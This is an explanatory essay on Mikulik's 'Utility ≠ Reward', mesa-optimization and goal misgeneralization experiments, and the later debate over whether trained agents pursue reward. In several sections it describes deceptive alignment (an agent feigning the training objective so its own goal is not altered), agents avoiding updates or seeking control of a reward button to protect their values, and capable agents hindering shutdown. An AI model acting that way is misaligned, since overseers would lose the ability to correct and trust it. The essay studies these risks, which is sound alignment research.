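# "Utility ≠ Reward": why a trained agent's objective can differ from its training reward

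## What the 2019 essay argued

*Utility ≠ Reward*, a 2019 essay by the researcher Vladimir Mikulik, argues that an AI system trained by reinforcement learning may not aim to collect as much reward as possible, though textbooks often describe this as its single objective. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment, and a training process scores its behavior with a number called the reward, then adjusts the program so that well-rewarded behavior becomes more common. An agent that training has selected for earning reward may pursue another goal that happened to go along with reward during training, or it may pursue no goal at all.

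The essay's main example is a maze. Suppose engineers train an agent on mazes where every exit door is red, and reward it whenever it reaches the exit. They then freeze the agent, so that it no longer changes, and put it in new mazes with blue exits and red objects scattered about. Knowing the reward isn't enough to predict whether the agent will head for the exits or the red objects, because that depends on what it learned.

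Mikulik argues mainly that training an agent on a reward does not, by definition, make that reward the agent's goal. An agent could still come to pursue reward, and finding out what a particular system pursues requires evidence about that system.

The essay grew out of a talk Mikulik gave at the 2019 Human-Aligned AI Summer School. Its ideas come from joint work with Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and Joar Skalse. In June 2019, the four of them and Scott Garrabrant had published a much longer report, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Mikulik meant the essay as an informal introduction to that report and left most of the detailed analysis there.

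### Where reward enters

The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions based on what the agent observes. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. We write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy picks action a after observation s.

Policy gradient methods, a large family of training methods, adjust θ directly. They let the agent run through an episode (one maze, say), add up the reward from the whole episode into a total R, called the return, and then shift the parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of the company's teaching pages on the subject, has the simplest form of that direction:

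∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · R ]

Here J(θ) is the expected return, and ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the change in the parameters that would make the action at step t more probable. The formula multiplies that change by R, sums over the steps of the episode, and averages over the episodes that the current policy produces. In practice, training estimates this average from a sample of episodes. A larger positive return raises the probability of an episode's actions more, and a negative return lowers it. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this family, works this way, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) covers it.

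So reward acts as a multiplier on changes to the policy and is not normally an input to it. At a junction in the maze, the agent computes its turn using only the observation and the parameters. Once the engineers freeze the parameters, they could switch the reward off or reverse its sign without changing the agent's behavior.

### Optimized and optimizing

Mikulik introduces the claim about reward with a more general distinction between what a system is optimized for and what it is optimizing for. Designers have optimized bottle caps to keep liquid in bottles, but a bottle cap is not trying to do anything. Humans, by contrast, do have goals. Viewed abstractly, evolution is a search through configurations of matter for ones that replicate well, and it has made humans good at replicating. Yet people mostly care about things close to replication, such as starting a family or leaving a legacy,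 rather than replication itself. Mikulik remarks that donating sperm and eggs would be far more popular if people cared about replication itself.

Hubinger and colleagues concede that the analogy with evolution would not hold up under intense scrutiny. They note, for instance, that evolution specifies a brain only indirectly, through DNA, while machine learning sets a network's parameters directly. Early humans also had no way to learn that genes existed, whereas an advanced AI system may find plenty of information about its own training. The human case makes it plausible that a search process can produce a competent, goal-directed system whose goal differs from the search's own objective, but it gives little help in estimating how often machine learning would do so.

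The report also calls the training process the base optimizer and what it selects for the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. A trained system that performs optimization is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the goal it pursues is its mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Under this definition, a policy that consists of well-tuned reflexes is not an optimizer, however much reward it earns.

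Mikulik uses "optimizer" loosely to talk about goal-directed systems, and "utility" just as loosely for whatever goal a system pursues, without implying that the system maximizes a utility function. In later forum comments, Mikulik was willing to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but kept the claim that their goals, however they are described, are in general distinct from the reward.

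Will training produce goal-directed systems in the first place? Mikulik's guess for highly capable AI is yes, with the admission that evidence is hard to come by. The report has an argument from the variety of tasks. Suppose that there are N kinds of situation, each of which calls for a completely different policy, and that the training process has a budget P of optimization to spend. It can spend f(x) of the budget on building a system that does an amount x of its own searching in whatever situation it meets. The rest goes into tuning responses in advance, and has to be spread over all N situations. Each situation then receives

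(P − f(x))/N + x

As N grows, tuning in advance contributes less and searching on the spot contributes more. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. It gives a reason to expect some pressure toward goal-directed systems in varied environments, but it doesn't identify a threshold at which that pressure would be enough to produce them.

### The maze agent in the test

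Mikulik considers three things the maze agent might do when the doors turn blue. It might solve the new mazes as well as the old ones, break down and twitch or walk into walls, or walk competently to the red object in every maze. Unlike an agent that breaks down, one that walks to the red object has kept its skill, but it now applies that skill to something for which nobody rewarded it. The reward was for reaching doors in every case, so any difference between a door-seeking agent and a red-seeking one must lie in their policies.

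Hubinger and colleagues use nearly the same example and write the two objectives as O_base (1 for reaching a door, otherwise 0) and O_alt (1 for reaching something red, otherwise 0). The two are equal on the training mazes, so the reward there gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

The following numerical example of the red-seeking case was made for this report. Suppose the policy scores every object in view and chooses among them by softmax, so the probability of each choice is proportional to e raised to its score. The score is a weighted sum of two features, color and shape. Color has strength 2 for red objects and 0 for others, while shape has strength 1 for doors and 0 for other objects. Both weights start at zero. In every training maze, the agent chooses between a red exit door and a dead end with neither feature, and only the door brings reward.

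Each rewarded choice then raises each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature. After some training the weights are 2c for color and c for shape, where c grows with the amount of training. The red door scores 2 × 2c + 1 × c = 5c and the dead end 0, so at c = 1 the agent already picks the door more than 99% of the time. In the test, a red distractor scores 2 × 2c = 4c and a blue door only c. The probability that the agent goes for the distractor is

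e^(4c) / (e^(4c) + e^c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3c))

which at c = 1 is about 95%. More training of the same kind makes matters worse: at c = 2 the figure is above 99%.

The reward in this example is correct. The agent prefers red because color happens to register twice as strongly as shape. With equal strengths, it would choose between the two objects at random. Adding mazes with blue doors and red distractors to the training would help, but slowly. Each rewarded choice of the blue door raises the shape weight and lowers the color weight, but at c = 1 the policy makes that choice only about one time in twenty, and in this simple method a choice that earns zero changes nothing. The policy acquires its lasting preference for red without any search, so by the strict definition it is not a mesa-optimizer and has no mesa-objective.

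### Why the goal and the reward might come apart

Mikulik expects a gap by default, for two reasons. One is that reward is ambiguous: many objectives lead to the same behavior in training and to different behavior elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues add a case where more careful reading of the training data would not help. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants the lamp lit will both press the button as often as they can. The timing of the reward does show that the lamp is what counts. But the training process selects agents by what they do, and these two do the same thing. In symbols:

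θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π|θ)]

Training searches for the parameters θ* whose policy performs best on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects this search only through the policy it produces, so training could also select any other mesa-objective that produces an equally good policy.

This argument rests on the large number of wrong objectives, which makes a wrong one likely only if training does not strongly favor the right one. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that training instead favors wrong objectives, because among so many there will usually be some that are simpler to encode than the right one. This is a conjecture about how training favors simplicity, and it could fail where the right objective is itself simple.

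The other reason is that pursuing a proxy, something that tends to accompany the reward, can take less computation than pursuing the reward itself. Food, company and the avoidance of pain are fairly easy to aim at, and for our ancestors they went together with survival and reproduction. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who cares about avoiding pain can skip that calculation. In their account, training does this work in advance, so the agent can use its computation to find better plans. This creates a problem for safety, because penalizing a system for long computation might discourage it from searching internally but would also favor proxies in any system that searched anyway.

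Mikulik argues that a system's motives matter even when it performs well. They would not matter in practice if the system performed optimally in every situation, but at best engineers know that it is optimal in the situations it was trained on. Suppose they had a proof that pursuing a certain objective is safe and useful, and trained an agent with exactly that objective as its reward. The proof would not show that the agent is safe and useful, because the agent might have learned a different objective that earns just as much reward in training but leads to different behavior when something unusual happens.

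### Whether a policy can pursue reward it never receives as input

Mikulik's argument that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective does not hold as it stands. Mikulik infers this from the fact that the policy makes each decision without the reward signal, because one cannot pursue something one has "no direct access to". In standard training the policy does decide without the reward signal, as the policy gradient formula shows. But people often pursue things they have no direct access to, such as their reputation after death, by acting on beliefs about them. An agent could likewise learn a representation of what its training process rewards and use it to predict and choose actions that would score well, without receiving the reward as an input.

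Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways the base objective can get into a trained system. In internalization, training builds it into the mesa-objective. In modeling, the system learns about the base objective as a fact about the world, from the information it receives while running. Its own objective may then come to "point to" that model, so that the system pursues whatever it takes the base objective to be.

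Training methods also differ in whether the agent has to represent its objective. Q-learning agents learn a function that predicts the return from each available action, then take the action with the highest prediction. Mikulik observed in a forum comment that if the learning goes well, this function literally represents the agent's objective. A policy trained by direct policy optimization is supposed to score well on an objective but doesn't have to represent it. Mikulik was unsure whether a Q-learning agent should count as an optimizer, but it clearly chooses actions using a learned estimate of reward.

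This step therefore supports a narrower claim than the essay's wording suggests. The reward signal is not an input to the agent's decision, so the agent can pursue a goal only through something it has learned, which could be a representation of doors, redness or reward. Mikulik comes close to this point in the next sentence, expressing the hope that the policy's objective will be an accurate representation of the reward. Whether trained agents actually come to value reward became a separate dispute after Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

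### Finding out what a system is after

Mikulik describes a behavioral and an internal approach to identifying an agent's objective when the reward does not reveal it. The behavioral approach treats the system as a black box and infers an objective from the outcomes its decisions lead to. Inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods that reconstruct a reward function from behavior, works this way. But behavior generally fits more than one reward function. Without further restrictions, it is also too easy to find some objective, since, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, even a bottle cap perfectly fulfills the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

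The internal approach is to look inside the system for the algorithm that produces its decisions. Mikulik preferred this approach as the more explanatory one, and also gave a practical reason in a forum comment. If a system makes its choices by evaluating X, Mikulik argued, we can at least expect the description "it pursues X" to fail where that evaluation is not properly connected to the rest of the system. Inferring an objective from behavior alone does not show where the description might fail.

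A toy case in the report shows how observing an agent can mislead. An agent moves on a three-by-three grid for five episodes. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training can alter the agent only after each of the first two episodes. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three. An agent that understood this would behave throughout training just like one that wanted to reach A.

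Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. They did not think the systems of 2019 produced dangerous mesa-optimizers, and the conditions for deceptive alignment are demanding. The agent needs a goal that extends beyond the next update, some model of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of being altered will pass. But where these conditions hold, more tests like those in training would not expose the deception. Examining the agent's internals was also difficult at the time. Mikulik considered learned systems more or less hopelessly opaque, apart perhaps from the visual features in image models.

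### Three tasks for alignment research

Mikulik proposes three research tasks and argues that guaranteeing the safety of AI built with current methods requires success in at least one. The first is to prevent unintended goal-directedness. Some developers may want a tool with no goals of its own, but goal-directed animals evolved without anyone intending it, and a strong enough training process might likewise produce a goal-directed classifier simply because it classifies better. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping each system to a narrow task, which reduces the benefit of searching for solutions as it runs, though this may also reduce performance.

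For systems that do have goals, the work can be split into outer and inner alignment. As Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), outer alignment means matching the training objective to what humans want, and inner alignment means matching the model's actual objective to the training objective. According to Mikulik, much of the progress up to 2019 had been on outer alignment, in the search for better reward functions. Even a perfect solution to outer alignment would not fix the red-seeking maze agent, because the engineers already rewarded what they intended, which was reaching doors.

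The last task, which Mikulik calls end-to-end alignment, drops the requirement that the agent's goal match the reward. Engineers would use the reward as a tool for producing a system with a good goal, even if the reward, taken literally, describes something else. In the two-feature illustration, for example, they might give extra reward for blue doors, although they do not care about blue, because this would make the agent less drawn to red. Mikulik found the idea attractive but could not say how it would work in practice. Engineers would need to understand well how rewards shape goals, and in 2019 there was little evidence on that. The maze agent was a thought experiment. Mikulik listed building convincing small-scale versions of it as future work, and other researchers later built them.

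## Early objections and experiments with small agents, 2019–2023

The first comment under the essay objected to its title. The reader already used "utility versus reward" to distinguish utility-maximizing agents, which have a goal about the world, such as making paperclips, from reward-maximizing agents, which try to get high values of a signal they receive. The essay instead distinguishes a system's goal from its training criterion, and the reader asked for different terms before people began to confuse the two distinctions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, added that the reader's distinction had been around for a while and pointed to Daniel Dewey's paper *Learning What to Value*.

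Mikulik replied that "utility" and "reward" were only meant as friendlier words for mesa-objective and base objective. Mikulik also suggested that the distinction between utility maximizers and reward maximizers might be nearly the same as the one between mesa-objective and base objective. A utility maximizer has its own representation of a goal, while a reward maximizer has something more like a pointer to an outside signal, so both distinctions separate what is inside the agent from what is outside it.

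Issa Rice disagreed in a comment archived on the AI Alignment Forum under *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*. Rice distinguished three things: the reward used in training, a mechanism inside the agent that stands in for that reward, and the goal the agent ends up pursuing. In humans, these would be reproductive fitness, the brain's pleasure system, and whatever a person would value after long reflection. The essay separates fitness from the other two, whereas the older distinction is mostly between pleasure and considered values. Rice gave the example of rats, which will stimulate their own pleasure centers if they can but don't alter themselves to believe they have left many descendants. "The agent pursues reward" can therefore mean that it pursues either the training reward or its internal stand-in. An agent might tamper with the stand-in without changing the number the training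 process records.

### If the agent could see its reward

Another commenter responded to Mikulik's claim that a policy cannot pursue a reward it has no access to by asking what would happen if engineers gave it access. If people had a small light in the corner of their vision that came on whenever they did something that increased the number or fitness of their descendants, they would still have to make plans, but they would be better at judging which ones were promising. They might also have evolved to care about the light itself, and later found out that it was the output of some physical calculation. Similarly, an agent that observes its reward during training seems more likely to develop the goal of getting reward, and so to tamper with whatever computes it.

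One commenter pointed out that the reward may arrive only when an episode is over, too late to show to the agent. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft II, learned from a single reward at the end of each game. The commenter suggested joining several games into one long episode, so that the agent sees the results of earlier games while playing later ones.

A third participant, who had been thinking about the same question, published a proposal during the exchange. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) reports no results but suggests training an agent that sees the reward from its previous step, then altering the displayed reward during testing. An agent that keeps doing what the original reward favored has learned a goal in the environment, while one that follows the altered display has learned to pursue the displayed number. For comparison, other agents would see no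 reward, or would see the reward for each available action before choosing. This would test whether reward can become a small agent's goal, which the essay's argument leaves open.

### What to call the problem

Some readers accepted the worry but thought "mesa-optimizer" was too narrow a name for it. Shah separated three versions of the claim. In the most general version, a trained system fails in some arbitrary way in new situations. In the middle version, it fails in a way that makes it sensible to describe the system as having a goal that differs from the base objective. In the most specific version, the system contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. Shah thought most readers of *Risks from Learned Optimization* came away worrying about the most specific version, and would have preferred them to worry about the middle one.

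Mikulik basically agreed, and admitted to usually meaning the middle version when using the term. But Mikulik did not want to fall back on the most general version, suspecting that solutions would come from taking a definite view of how agents are built. Reviewing the essay more than a year after it appeared, Mikulik still largely stood by the argument but now thought it had been a mistake to make "mesa-optimisation" the main new term. Mikulik thought "learned goal-directedness" would have been better, though "quite a mouthful".

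### Capability and objective as separate axes

Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working in conditions unlike those of its training. In *2-D Robustness*, a short note from 2019, Mikulik proposed splitting this usually single quantity into two, whether a system's capabilities carry over to a new situation and whether its alignment with the base objective does. In the essay's maze, the twitching agent has lost its capabilities, and the red-seeking agent has lost only its alignment.

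Both agents score badly, but Mikulik considered the second kind of failure more dangerous in general, because a sufficiently capable agent might, for example, hinder people who try to shut it down. More robustness is therefore not always better. For some systems, engineers might prefer complete confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. Mikulik acknowledged that neither of the two axes he proposed had an obvious measure, whereas the drop in score between training and test is easy to measure.

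In the comments, one reader doubted that the axes could be separated. Suppose a robot plans its movements by search, and in a new environment the search fails to find the movements its reward function favors. This looks like a failure of capability. But an observer who assumes the robot plans perfectly will infer from its movements a different reward function from the one its designers put in, and conclude that the robot has the wrong objective.

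The difficulty is general, and the discussion traced it to a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. A policy can be written as π = p(R), where the planner p turns a reward function R into behavior. A planner that always chooses the best action for R behaves exactly like one that always chooses the worst action for −R. Similarly, the red-seeking maze agent might be good at finding red things, or it might be seeking doors but bad at recognizing them. The reader asked why, if behavior fits all these descriptions, a picture with two axes is better than one with a single axis.

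The respondent replied that the result concerns inferences from behavior without further assumptions, and that people nearly always have more to go on. They can often tell incompetence from a difference in aims, and they can run experiments, such as training the system a little further to see what changes. The respondent also thought it was worth distinguishing capability failures from alignment failures, because capability failures may disappear as systems grow, while alignment failures may get worse. I think the reply is right about what the theorem covers, but it implies that any claim about an agent's goal depends on the assumptions used to infer it.

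### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, included such assumptions in their definition of goal misgeneralization and gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, which the essay had described hypothetically. The first version of the paper, from 2021, used the term "objective robustness failure". The name "goal misgeneralization" came from Shah.

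Their definition compares two explanations of a path τ that the policy takes in the test. One explanation is an agent pursuing some reward function R. The other is a "device" d, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without any goal. Each explanation receives a probability, averaged over all the reward functions or devices under consideration:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d)

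Here η is the weight that each reward function or device has before anyone sees the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the policy earns little reward in the test, yet p_agt is on average larger than p_dev. Langosco and colleagues checked this on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they constructed by rule. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path leading straight to the goal's old location and 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and sensible weights are hard to choose, so in their main experiments they looked for a plausible goal that fitted the agents' behavior.

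Those experiments used games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically so that agents cannot succeed by memorizing a few. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles skillfully.

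The agent mainly tended to run right, but it was perhaps also weakly drawn to the coin. An agent that could not see coins would still run into some by accident. The researchers calculated how often such an agent would miss the coin, and the trained agent missed it somewhat less often.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization helped further. The two-feature example in the previous section suggested that such counterexamples would work slowly, but over 200 million training steps a small share was enough. The levels already varied in layout and difficulty, which had taught the agent to handle obstacles but not that the coin was the goal. The remedy worked because the researchers already knew they needed to vary the coin's position.

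In a maze game, the proxy was harder to remove. A mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was moved. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. "Go to the upper right" was still a useful rule when the cheese's position varied slightly in every level, whereas "run right" does not fit a coin in an entirely different place.

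### The yellow gem

Another version of the maze experiment comes closest to the essay's example. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, which was placed at random so that the agent couldn't learn to seek a location instead. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

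This result is less clearly an error than the CoinRun one. The coin in the CoinRun test is the same object that earned 10 points in training, so an agent that runs past it is failing at the task. Likewise, a blue exit in the essay's maze is still an exit. But neither the yellow gem nor the red line is a yellow line, and nothing in training indicated whether color or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the agent was meant to collect lines. The experiment does show that the agent strongly preferred to match color rather than shape, although the training reward didn't favor either. Something else in the training, such as the network's tendency to pick up some features more readily than others, must have produced that preference.

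### Keys as an end in themselves

In these games the proxy and the reward were perfectly or almost perfectly correlated during training. Matthew Barnett had proposed a different kind of test in 2019, in which the proxy is a means to the reward. The agent moves through a maze with keys and chests, each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns reward. Mikulik thought it one of the best proposals so far, but warned that an agent that failed the test would not automatically be a mesa-optimizer.

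Langosco and colleagues built the keys-and-chests game, in which an agent is rewarded for opening chests and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it had no use for half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already owned, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. This is possibly because the agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests, which makes collecting keys easier to learn. It did still open chests, so "collect keys, and sometimes visit chests" describes its goal better than "collect keys" alone.

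### One agent, two proxies

All these agents learned by an actor-critic method, in which a network outputs both a policy (the actor) and a prediction of how much reward will follow from the current situation (the critic). Training uses the critic's predictions to judge whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected. The critic seems a natural place to look for the agent's goal, since it represents how good a situation is.

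Langosco and colleagues tested the CoinRun critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The critic gave much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of which pixels affected its output highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The critic had apparently learned to assign high values to positions next to the wall.

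They then made the wall permeable. If the actor's goal matched the critic's values, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it after passing through. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although the reward was for neither.

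This limits how far Mikulik's remark about Q-learning agents, that their value function represents their objective, applies to other agents. In an actor-critic agent, the critic shapes the actor during training, but the actor selects actions without using the critic. Anyone who inferred this agent's goal from its critic would have predicted the wrong behavior. Langosco and colleagues also point out that, for the same reason, an actor could behave wrongly even if its critic had learned the true values.

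As the paper states, these experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. An agent can run past a coin by reflex, without any internal search, and the researchers did not look for one. In Shah's terms, the experiments support the middle version of the claim. They also show that high reward in training does not make reward the agent's goal. They offer little evidence on whether reward could become the goal, because these agents never observed their reward and had no apparent way to learn about their training process.

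### Inside a maze agent

Mikulik had hoped to find goals by looking inside a system, and the maze agents were small enough to try it on. Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer, Turner and colleagues tried this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They tested a network that had learned to find cheese in a five-by-five region at the top right of the maze, but they placed the cheese elsewhere. The mouse it controlled sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. They concluded that the network pursued several goals, each active only in some contexts.

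They also found eleven channels that tracked where the cheese was. Each channel is a set of internal values laid out like a map of the maze. They could steer the mouse toward a chosen location without retraining it, either by editing these values or by replacing them with values from a run where the cheese was elsewhere. Sometimes changing a single value was enough.

The control was only partial, and it worked less well for places far from the mouse's usual route to the top right corner. Several channels carried redundant information about the cheese, so no single channel held the goal. The channels also accounted only for the network's goal of reaching the cheese, which still competed with the pull toward the corner.

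## The dispute over whether agents pursue reward, 2022–2025

In July 2022, Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* addressed the case these experiments left open, in which agents are clever enough to know about their reward and their training. It argues that reward probably won't be such agents' main goal. Turner had believed that they try to maximize reward while doing a PhD on reinforcement learning theory.

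Turner doubts that training will produce "reward optimizers". A reward optimizer earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, it would choose the reward that comes from eating pizza over the pizza itself. The definition covers only behavior, so a reward optimizer need not represent reward internally or search for ways to get it. If task and reward always occur together in training, an agent's behavior there cannot show whether it is a reward optimizer.

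### Pizza and trash

Turner's first example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward. This process is called credit assignment. Those thoughts were mostly about the world, such as that the shop was nearby, the friends were good company, and the slice was close enough to bite. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and the person would later act for the sake of reward a little more often. A person can therefore become a reward optimizer, but the most direct path starts with someone who already acts for reward.

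Turner answers the question of why an agent wouldn't have such thoughts early in training by asking why an agent that puts trash away in a blue room wouldn't come to care about blue walls. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the walls stay blue whatever the agent does, while the reward depends on its actions. Predicting reward therefore helps the agent choose what to do, unlike predicting wall color.

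In the other main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Turner replaces "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid suggesting pleasure. Suppose the robot works out that the button changes how it thinks, and considers pressing the button itself. Doing so would make it more likely to press the button again. But training has strengthened its habits of dealing with trash, and a robot that cared about the button would leave the trash lying around. Turner concludes that a robot intelligent enough to see this would leave the button alone. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, added that the robot, unlike a reward optimizer, might still want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values, rather than to press it.

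### The selection argument

People often expect trained agents to pursue reward because training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce humans who aim at it, so selection alone cannot show that an agent will pursue reward.

Turner's more specific reply is that training selects for whatever always accompanies reward just as strongly as for reward itself. Mikulik had used this ambiguity to show that the maze agent might want red things instead of doors, and Turner treats reward as another goal an agent might have learned. By this argument, a reward optimizer has no advantage in training over an agent that wants to do the task. The reply holds only while reward and task match exactly, and several of the objections below are about cases where they differ.

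### Beyond Mikulik's essay

In a footnote, Turner credits *Utility ≠ Reward* with the point that an agent optimized by reward may not be optimizing for reward, and he claims to go further in two ways. He argues that reward is a schedule for strengthening some computations over others, which makes it a different kind of object from a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are. He also argues that people should not read reward as encoding a goal at all, whereas Mikulik had still treated it as an objective that the agent might or might not share.

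Turner also predicts that trained agents probably won't strongly optimize any reward signal, a question Mikulik left open. They may care about reward as a secondary value, as many people seem to. Turner concedes that some people care about reward strongly, and calls this the best remaining evidence for reward optimizers.

The claim about what kind of thing reward is affects what researchers work on, though they can't predict anything about a given agent from it alone. Turner advises them to stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize and instead ask which rewards produce good thinking in the agent. This approach is close to what Mikulik had called end-to-end alignment.

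### The button that nobody presses

Convergence theorems seem to support the view that agents pursue reward, because they give conditions under which a learning algorithm is certain to learn the policy that earns the most reward. Turner answers that real agents don't meet those conditions, since an agent that tried every action even once would quickly kill itself. If the theorems applied to people, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

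An invented example puts numbers on this. An agent can do its task immediately for a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or it can walk for two steps and press a button on the third for a reward of 10. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Value iteration is a planning method that knows the rules of the environment and repeatedly recalculates the value of each position from the positions that can follow it. Let V₂ be the value of standing at the button, V₁ the value of being one step away, and V₀ the value of the start:

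V₂ = 10

V₁ = 0.9 × 10 = 9

V₀ = max(1, 0.9 × 9) = 8.1

If all values begin at zero, the start is worth 1 after the first two rounds of calculation and 8.1 after the third. The agent then heads for the button, although it has never pressed it.

A policy gradient learner has only its own experience to go on. Suppose it tries the button in one episode out of a million. The chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 episodes is

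1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 1%

In the other 99% of training runs, the reward of 10 never enters an update, so it does not affect the policy. The exact gradient of the expected return points toward the button, but training estimates the gradient from samples, and each sampled episode of the task pushes the policy very slightly away from it. Even a single press might make little difference. If the policy chooses by softmax and the learning rate is 0.1, one press raises the button's score by 0.1 × 8.1 = 0.81. That multiplies its odds by e^0.81, or about 2.2, so the agent would then press it roughly twice in a million episodes.

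This result holds only if the agent almost never comes across the button by chance and can't work out how much reward the button gives without pressing it.

### Was the point new?

The essay drew 89 comments on the AI Alignment Forum. Chris van Merwijk, who had worked on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, wrote that the report had already made the basic point. Turner disagreed, because the report consistently calls the reward function an objective. Van Merwijk asked what would change if the report dropped the word "objective". Under either description, reward affects behavior only by strengthening computations in the model, and readers would have to understand this to make sense of the report's account of deceptive alignment.

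That part of the dispute is about wording, since Turner and van Merwijk would expect the same behavior from the same agent. Hubinger and Turner also disagreed about how many researchers had understood the point. Hubinger thought most alignment researchers had. Turner described a senior researcher who made the mistake when asked to predict the result of a particular training setup, and then acknowledged it. Turner added that Shah also regularly had to explain the point to people. Turner later reread *Utility ≠ Reward*, was "pleasantly surprised by its treatment", and became more willing to believe that at least some people had understood.

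### Would a reward-seeker score better?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems on human preferences, made the most substantial objection in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so training should favor reward-seeking over time. He also doubted the evidence from humans, because human brains seem to do much more than search for a policy that earns reward.

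Turner replied that training can strengthen only what an agent does, and that an agent which understands its training can influence what gets strengthened. Suppose an agent has been earning a reward of 1 for each raspberry, and a maze now contains a blueberry worth 100. The agent might foresee that getting the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker that collects fewer raspberries, and so stay out of the maze. Its training data would then include no blueberries, so no update would favor them.

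Jacob Cannell found this combination of abilities bizarre. He argued that an agent that can predict how an update will change it can also predict the reward of 100, and that a sensible planner would pursue it. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an existing agent that plans with a learned model of its environment, would do so. Turner answered that people knew vices were habit-forming long before they knew about reward circuits in the brain, but he was unsure how often an agent would avoid a reward because of how the update would change it. Here the two sides do predict different behavior, but EfficientZero getting the reward would be weak evidence about agents in general, because its designers built it to plan using predicted reward.

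Christiano thought incomplete exploration could leave an agent wanting the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Steve Byrnes, who studies AI designs that learn like the brain, disagreed. He argued that if task and reward coincide in the first few examples, the agent may come to want either or both. If it mostly wants the task and is by then smart and aware of its situation, it may deliberately avoid situations where the two differ, as Byrnes avoids highly addictive drugs. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, added that even without deliberate avoidance, an agent that has not explored everything may settle on a goal other than reward before training converges.

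Lukas Finnveden accepted Byrnes's scenario for an environment where reward matches the task almost perfectly except in a few extreme cases, such as when the AI seizes control of the reward. Finnveden found it less plausible where small mismatches are always present. For example, an AI that learns from human ratings can almost always score slightly better by working out what the human will rate highest. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but said that other factors could favor a policy that scores slightly worse, such as regularization, which penalizes some parameter settings.

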